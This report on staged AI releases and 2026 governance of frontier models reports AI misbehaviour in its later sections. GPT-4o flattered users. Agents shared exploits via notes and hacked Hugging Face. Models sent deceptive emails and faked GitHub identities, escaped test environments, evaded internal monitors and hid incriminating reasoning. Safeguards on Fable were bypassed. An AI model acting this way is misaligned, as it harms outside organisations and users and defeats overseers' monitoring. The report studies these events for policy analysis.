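Solaiman found that developers, especially large companies with powerful models, had tended to limit access to language models since GPT-2. Limiting access makes rollback possible but leaves outsiders more dependent on the company for evidence. In June 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

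The pace of release has also changed. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. GPT-2's staged release allowed nine months for such research, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI extended a ChatGPT update to all users in about a day.

### How rare can a harm be and still escape?

Suppose 10,000 people try a new system and none of them comes to harm. A simple formula gives the highest rate of harm that is still plausible. If each user has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that all n users escape is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives pn ≈ 3, so the upper limit, with 95% confidence, is:

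p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. For 10,000 users, the limit is 3 in 10,000. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A harm at that rate would affect 150,000 of them.

The limit is a worst case, not an estimate, since the real rate could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. The rule also applies separately to each subgroup. If 500 of the 10,000 testers were teenagers, the limit for teenagers would be 3 in 500, or about 1 in 167. A test that is reassuring about users in general may therefore provide little reassurance about the group people are most worried about.

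The formula also assumes that the company would notice every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many people they studied, and for how long. Similarly, *Missing data as data* argues that if nobody reports a burglary, that is better evidence that none occurred when 99% of residents have answered than when 10% have.

Even a very large test can miss a rare harm if most cases go unreported. If a harm affects one user in a million, a company that tests with 5 million users, about 1% of ChatGPT's users at the time, should expect five cases. But if people report only 1% of cases, it should expect 0.05 reports, and the chance of receiving even one is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%. To rule out a harm this rare with 95% confidence from an absence of reports, the company would need 300 million users in the test, which is most of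 its users.

Looking for cases directly works much better than waiting for reports. If every case were detected, 3 million users would be enough. This is a strong reason to check a sample of conversations, but doing so means reading what people may have written in private, and automated checks also make errors.

Many harms also happen without the system, so the company has to detect an increase in them. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Most of them might have shown such signs anyway. If an update raised the figure by a tenth, it would affect another 56,000 people. The company would need about 2.4 million users in each group of a randomised test to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, even if it could classify every user correctly.

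### Harms that a bigger test can miss

A test that ends too soon can miss slow harms, however many users it includes. A week-long test with 10 million users gives no direct evidence about the effects of using a chatbot every day for a year. A company can keep the test running after launch by withholding the update from a small group, but it will have to decide whether to release the update to everyone else before the results are in.

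Other harms depend on how many people have the system. If Freelancer.com had given its cover-letter tool to 1% of its members, employers would have had little reason to change how they read letters. The members with the tool might have received more callbacks than the others, because employers would still have trusted tailored letters, so the small test could have looked like a success.

A larger random test wouldn't fix this. If half the freelancers had the tool and employers lost trust in everyone's letters, the other half would suffer too. The company couldn't measure that shared loss by comparing the two groups.

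A staged release can also miss harms that users enjoy. If people like flattery, a test that counts likes will score flattery as an improvement, and a larger test will only make the company more confident in that mistaken conclusion. This is roughly what happened with GPT-4o.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to make better use of feedback, memory and recent information. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update went wrong. During training, several signals score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, and the new signal, together with other changes, probably weakened the one that had limited sycophancy, the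 tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement.

The combined version then went through OpenAI's usual checks and did well on the fixed sets of test questions. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly measured whether the model would help with deliberate misuse, and none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that these users were also more likely to come back every day.

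The one warning came from people who had talked to the model at length. OpenAI says some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to praise users and prolong conversations, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. In either version, OpenAI had a warning before launch and gave more weight to the A/B test.

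The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

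OpenAI made the correction quickly once it decided to act, but its rollout had left no time to learn from a partial release. If it had paused at 1% of users, the release would have reached about 5 million people. Complaints began almost at once, so those users would probably have made enough of them to stop the launch.

The rollback did not remove the problem either. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the overly sycophantic updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI had little basis for judging how safe the older version was, because it had not been testing for sycophancy then either.

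There had been earlier warnings. In March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. In 2020, OpenAI staff had debated the risks of emotional dependence on chatbots made with its technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

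The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases suggest that the problem was much more serious than irritating praise. They do not measure the damage from the April update, however, because it was in use for only a few days and some of these people might have become ill anyway.

Users' tendency to return was also an ambiguous result. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since distress may lead people to use ChatGPT more, but the link was a good reason not to treat daily use as evidence of benefit.

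### Did OpenAI change its process?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and explain known limitations when it announced an update.

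OpenAI soon carried out part of this. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, reported a sycophancy test on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI was now using live tests to measure sycophancy as well as users' approval. The improved test score calls for some caution because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training signal, and a model can learn what a particular score rewards.

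In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and responses to mental health problems. The evidence from 2026 is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to ChatGPT, has no section on sycophancy, though the company may still test for it internally. The report does cover emotional reliance, and two kinds of evidence in it conflict, as they did in April 2025.

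In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of the main new model's messages that broke OpenAI's safety rules tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. However, a live experiment found no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate why the two results differed.

This decision was easier to defend than the one in 2025. The live experiment measured the harmful behaviour directly, and the simulations were deliberately harder than ordinary use. The new model also did better than the May version, which had scored 85.2%. But a live experiment can easily miss a rare failure, and difficult simulations are designed to find failures that ordinary conversations seldom produce. Holding the update back until OpenAI could explain the difference would have been safer, but it would also have delayed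 a model that made fewer factual errors about medicine.

Outsiders cannot easily check the most important promise, that testers' unease can stop a launch. A safety report on a released model describes a launch that went ahead, so outsiders would also need to know which versions OpenAI rejected, and why.

OpenAI still faced pressure to please users. Some people found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August, but Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reports that it did not do so until 13 February 2026, when GPT-4o was still its highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

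### Using the order of release as an experiment

Harms to whole communities are easier to measure if a company releases a system to one community at a time, because researchers can compare communities that have it with communities still waiting. If the order is random, this is a stepped-wedge trial. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) reviewed 12 early trials or plans for trials of this kind.

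Suppose a health service wants to introduce a program that writes up doctors' notes, and divides its clinics into four groups by drawing lots:

| Clinics | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Without | With | With | With | With |
| Group B | Without | Without | With | With | With |
| Group C | Without | Without | Without | With | With |
| Group D | Without | Without | Without | Without | With |

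In month 3, researchers can compare groups A and B with groups C and D. A flu outbreak that month should affect all four groups about equally, so it won't look like an effect of the program. Comparing each group only with itself before and after the change would mix the outbreak's effect with the program's. Researchers can also see whether an effect grows, since in month 4 group A is in its third month of using the program and group C is in its first. By month 5, no clinic is left without the program to compare against, so the health service has to collect its evidence before then.

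Staged rollouts already happen. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* describes a university health system that tried an AI scribe with 31 doctors for two months, then offered it to all its other doctors in four waves between October 2024 and January 2025. Drawing lots for the order of the waves would take little extra effort and would allow a fair comparison even if some doctors chose not to use the tool, as long as researchers compared whole clinics and not just the doctors who used it.

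Researchers disagree about when such a trial is ethical. Brown and Lilford think it particularly suitable for an intervention that is expected to do more good than harm, because everyone eventually gets it. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that if there is no real doubt about the benefit, measuring it is a poor reason to make anyone wait, but accepts the design where a gradual rollout is unavoidable. Many AI releases are gradual anyway, so the objection has little force for them. A more serious worry is that the schedule ends with everyone exposed, even if the early results are bad. A company can avoid that by putting a release gate before each wave and accepting that it may never finish the trial.

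Freelancer.com could have introduced its tool in one category of work at a time, perhaps starting with translation or web design. GPT-4, released a month earlier, would also have affected the categories still waiting for the tool, so researchers could have separated the two effects better than they could afterwards. The comparison would still have understated the tool's effect if employers who hired both translators and designers stopped trusting letters from either, or if freelancers in the waiting categories wrote their letters with GPT-4.

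### Facebook's spread across US colleges

Facebook's early growth shows that researchers can learn a lot from a staggered release, but much less when nobody randomises it. Facebook opened to students at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college, and opened to the public in September 2006. Before then, a student needed an email address from a supported college to join. By September 2005, about 85% of students at those colleges had a profile.

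In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin reconstructed the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of its front page. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health between 2000 and 2008. The survey did not ask who used Facebook, so they compared whole colleges before and after Facebook arrived. An advantage of this comparison is that the estimate includes effects on students who never joined but whose friends did.

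They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose an index of poor mental health rises from 10 to 14 at a college that gets Facebook, and from 8 to 10 at one still waiting for it. The rises are 4 points and 2 points, so the estimated effect of Facebook is the difference, 2 points. The method assumes that without Facebook the index would have changed by the same number of points at both colleges.

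After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations. That is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, and is about 22% of the estimated effect of losing a job. The effect was larger for students already at higher risk of mental illness. It also grew with each semester of exposure, so a short trial would have understated it. Other results suggested that Facebook made students compare their own social lives unfavourably with other people's.

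The study's main weakness is the order of the rollout. Facebook went first to selective colleges, where students already had worse mental health. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that this initial difference was about as large as the effect the study found. If mental health was changing differently at the two kinds of college for other reasons, the method would wrongly attribute that to Facebook. In the example above, the waiting college's index rose by a quarter. If the other college's index would also have risen by a quarter without Facebook, from 10 to 12.5, Facebook's effect would be 1.5 points instead of 2.

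Eckles also notes that the result depends on including both the first and the last groups of colleges, which means comparing places like Harvard with community colleges. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant. This does not refute the study, because chance could explain the difference between the two estimates, and dropping data makes any estimate less certain. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that the groups were drifting apart before Facebook arrived. A separate comparison of students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time also pointed to harm.

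The study is good evidence that early Facebook may have harmed students, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The study also covers only a version without the news feed and many other features of later social media. Releasing Facebook to colleges in a random order would have removed the most serious objection. Facebook had practical reasons to expand gradually, including limited server capacity, but it also wanted to seem exclusive and to reach colleges before competitors did. A random order would have meant giving up some of that commercial advantage.

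The results appeared in 2022, sixteen years after Facebook opened to the public. The health survey ran twice a year during the expansion, so researchers working with the company could have produced a first estimate while some colleges still lacked access. Because the effect seems to have grown with exposure, that estimate would probably have been smaller and less certain than the published one. Facebook would have had to decide how long to wait for a better estimate.

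## Who decides when a frontier model is released?

In the United States, the company that built a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) still has the legal right to decide when to release it. In practice, the federal government gained considerable influence over that decision during 2026. It made one company withdraw two models and approved the first customers for another company's model. It has not published the rules it follows. The European Commission has published powers to restrict such models, in effect since August, but it uses them mainly after a model is on the market.

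### Anthropic holds back a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), Anthropic gave access to a small group that included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to look for flaws in their own products.

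Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone who finds such a flaw can use it to break in until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have started searching for flaws before any fixes existed.

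OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 to learn how people might misuse it, whereas Anthropic already had a good idea of what Mythos could do and intended this delay to give software makers time to prepare. To decide when to end such a delay, a company needs to know how many of the important flaws people have fixed, which it can't learn by testing the model. The software makers' head start also lasts only until someone else releases a similar model, which Willison expected before long.

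### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic made that decision itself. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offered the government a part in later ones. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and set a threshold.
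2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether a model passes the threshold. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

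In the order, the 30 days come before the first outside partners receive the model, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may then have the model to themselves. A model could spend a month with the government and several more with selected companies before anyone else could use it.

Taking part is voluntary, and under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or approval system. This is weaker than a ban on licensing because it limits only what officials can do under that section. Another section preserves departments' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of these powers ten days later.

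### The export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, while a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Anthropic set them so cautiously that they caught some harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

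At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

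The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Several found the same flaws, and all of them could produce the same exploit, including Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable did not stop attackers from doing what the Amazon researchers had done. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders couldn't weigh it against the government's reasons because the directive gave hardly any.

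Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

A government can evidently get a hosted model withdrawn within hours, which is useful in an emergency. But the government in this case had not told developers what would count as an emergency. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to justify withdrawal, every developer would have to stop releasing models, because nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that resist every bypass attempt. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent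 process set out in statute.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. It has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first. A published scale would help both sides, but companies should not be the only ones writing the standard for recalling their own products.

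### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

OpenAI's next model went through government checks before its general release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) announced a preview for trusted partners whose names the company had shared with the government. According to The Information, Sam Altman had been blunter in a memo to staff, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

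About 20 partners took part in the preview, according to Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. After the administration approved a broad release, OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI described its participation as voluntary. No law compelled it, but the government had just taken Anthropic's models off the market. That may not fully explain OpenAI's decision, because *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's withdrawal. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

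GPT-5.6 had not reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, which is a fair reason for some extra caution.

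Critics were more worried about how the government had decided. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report the concern that without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour some companies. According to Quartz, Altman confirmed in July that the government was discussing taking a stake in OpenAI. If it took one, it could profit from approving OpenAI's models quickly and its competitors' models slowly.

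### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to turn the voluntary process into a framework, and a White House official said they had met the deadline. On 4 August, staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people familiar with those discussions, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*:

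- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- Officials want companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.

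Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the review would also restrict what a company can do with its model internally. It is unclear who the trusted partners are and whether a foreign government could be one.

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but gave little explanation for withholding the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside experts' views, or something else.

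The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents.

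### How companies released later models

In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. The company itself decided to slow development until it had the safeguards its own framework required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

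The government also reviewed Astra under the voluntary process, which Altman called "productive", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). On 3 September OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying users and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

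Although OpenAI considered Astra more dangerous than GPT-5.6, Astra was due to reach ordinary customers sooner after its first outside release. The shorter gap makes more sense given that more of the checking took place before the launch and the public version lacked the strongest cyber capabilities.

Anthropic took a similar approach on 9 November, when it announced Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and a companion model, Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only organisations that pass the company's verification programmes can use Mythos 5.2. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on some of Anthropic's other models. Separating access this way means most users don't have to wait while software makers prepare, but it depends on the safeguards holding and on Anthropic checking its customers properly.

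| Model | First outside access in 2026 | Who limited access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Anthropic | Selected partners only |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Commerce Department, from 12 June | Public access again on 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Anthropic, then also the Commerce Department | Some US organisations regained access on 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Public release on 9 July |
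| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | OpenAI | Wider release planned within days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Anthropic | Vetted organisations only |

### Britain's early access

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. The Trump administration later asked US developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, so neither decision came with a public explanation.

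A second evaluator can catch errors that the first one missed, and the British institute can publish findings that a classified US process would keep secret. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access, so an ordinary customer would find such an attack harder. The institute still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating, so the public has some evidence beyond the developer's word.

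Testing by outsiders can also cause the harm it is meant to detect. Nolan reports that during the institute's evaluations in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. Any government that wants early access needs similar protections.

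### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Unlike the US process, these powers are binding, are set out in published law, and extend beyond hacking. Article 3 of the AI Act defines "systemic risk" to include foreseeable harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. But a provider does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so some of the harm may already have happened by the time the Commission acts.

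The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). If they are right, the Commission could restrict a finished model but would have no power over the tests that led to the hacks.

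The Commission also has less influence over the timing of a launch than Washington does. Axios' *AI+ Government* argues that US decisions matter most because the most advanced models are American. Keeping a model out of Europe would be expensive for its developer but would not stop someone elsewhere from using it to attack a European hospital.

### What the US review leaves out

The US benchmark measures offensive capability, or how well a model can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety to security since President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

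A hacking benchmark would not have detected the harm from the GPT-4o update that flattered its users, or from Freelancer.com's cover-letter tool, because neither harm involved hacking. The order does not direct officials to consider a model's effects on children, jobs or mental health, though people who hear that the government has approved a model might assume that officials did so.

The reviews may cover slightly more than the order does. Quartz reports that GPT-5.6's abilities in biology also drew federal scrutiny, and the framework's undefined "national security risks" could include biological weapons. Social effects, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, are far removed from those risks. It makes sense for the NSA not to review such effects, since an intelligence agency has no special insight into them, but the order doesn't assign any other agency to assess them before release.

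### Do the security reasons justify the process?

The security case for delay is good when a new model can do something that available models cannot, and defenders use the delay to fix flaws. Mythos Preview seems to have met the first condition. The Amazon technique apparently did not, if Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit. To justify a delay, a government should therefore ask both whether the model can do something dangerous and how it compares with what attackers can already get.

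There is also a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew its questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry Washington most. But hackers would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it.

People who disagree about AI regulation have objected to this secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, feared a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill to have a civilian agency oversee frontier models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition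 from the left and right has asked for the framework to be published.

A further problem, raised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch errors. The public would not see if the threshold was so high that it let dangerous models through or so low that it delayed harmless ones.

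The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. Such centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would be easier and would help with the complaint about unequal access.

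Companies that get early access can fix their own products first, and may learn to use a better model before their competitors do. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer government-reviewed models. Semafor notes that companies left out of the August briefing could find it hard to decide whether to take part in a process they had not seen. Nolan found disagreement about how excluding open models affects their developers, who face fewer obstacles but cannot offer customers a government-reviewed product.

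That exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. But many of the open models that worry US officials come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have little reason to volunteer for an NSA review. Including American open models would address only part of the risk, and might put their developers at a disadvantage.

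Delay also has drawbacks. Fable 5's withdrawal interrupted the work of legitimate users, and a defender without the best model may miss a flaw that an attacker later finds. GPT-5.6's general release and Astra's launch were 56 days apart, so a 30-day review would take up more than half of a similar interval. But much of that review could run alongside the company's own safety tests, and a wait of a few weeks is worthwhile if it prevents a serious attack. The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that 30 days may be too short to identify the risks.

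### Models that stay inside the company

All of these rules concern release, but a company can use a powerful model for months without releasing it. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies have found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

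Using a model internally is also deployment, because the model is doing real work. If it writes the company's code or helps to train the next model, its mistakes can affect people who have never had access to it. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began during internal use. Nolan summarises an account by OpenAI's security researchers, who traced the break-in to early May. AI agents working on the evaluation of an unreleased model had trouble completing their security tasks and began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face. Restricting customer access would not have prevented this, because no customers were involved.

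OpenAI has since tightened its internal controls. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter isolation for Astra and similar models, encryption of saved copies, and monitoring of everything they do, including their written reasoning. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. These findings are a good reason for someone outside the company to check the controls.

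The US process gives outsiders little opportunity to do that. Under the executive order, the government's 30 days run up to the date a developer plans to share a model with trusted partners, so a model the developer never plans to share has no such date. The framework's preference for models nearly ready for release also limits this opportunity, since employees may have been using a model for months by then. If the review limits employees' access, as Nolan believes, it does so only until the review ends.

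On 9 October the administration's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Reporting helps the government learn about a break-in after it has happened. A developer could reduce the chance of a break-in by notifying an outside evaluator and sharing the containment test results before using a new model across the company. This would take some time and create another place from which a model could leak. Leaving the decision entirely to the developer is riskier, because a company that decides a model is too dangerous to sell may still want to use it, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

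## What can be learned once a system is in use?

Monitoring a system in use can show what people do with it and catch failures that somebody notices and reports. It is much worse at revealing harm to people who don't use the system, or at separating the system's effects from those of other causes. Companies hold most of the useful records, so a regulator often knows less than the developer about a widely used product.

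Tests before release cannot replace those records. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six AI models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real use. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks largely by themselves, and had to decide what to do when they met a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its score a lot, and a false description had the opposite effect from a true one.

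This result is mildly reassuring, because people usually fear that models behave well only when they recognise a test. But the size of the gap depends on which real decisions count as comparable, and a developer that relied on the tests alone would have misjudged all six models.

### Three kinds of information

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide the information that becomes available after release into three kinds:

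| Information | Who usually holds it | Who else can see it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| How companies build a model into products, and in which industries | The company that hosts the model | Governments, partly, through business surveys | What people do with the products, and copies of open models on private computers |
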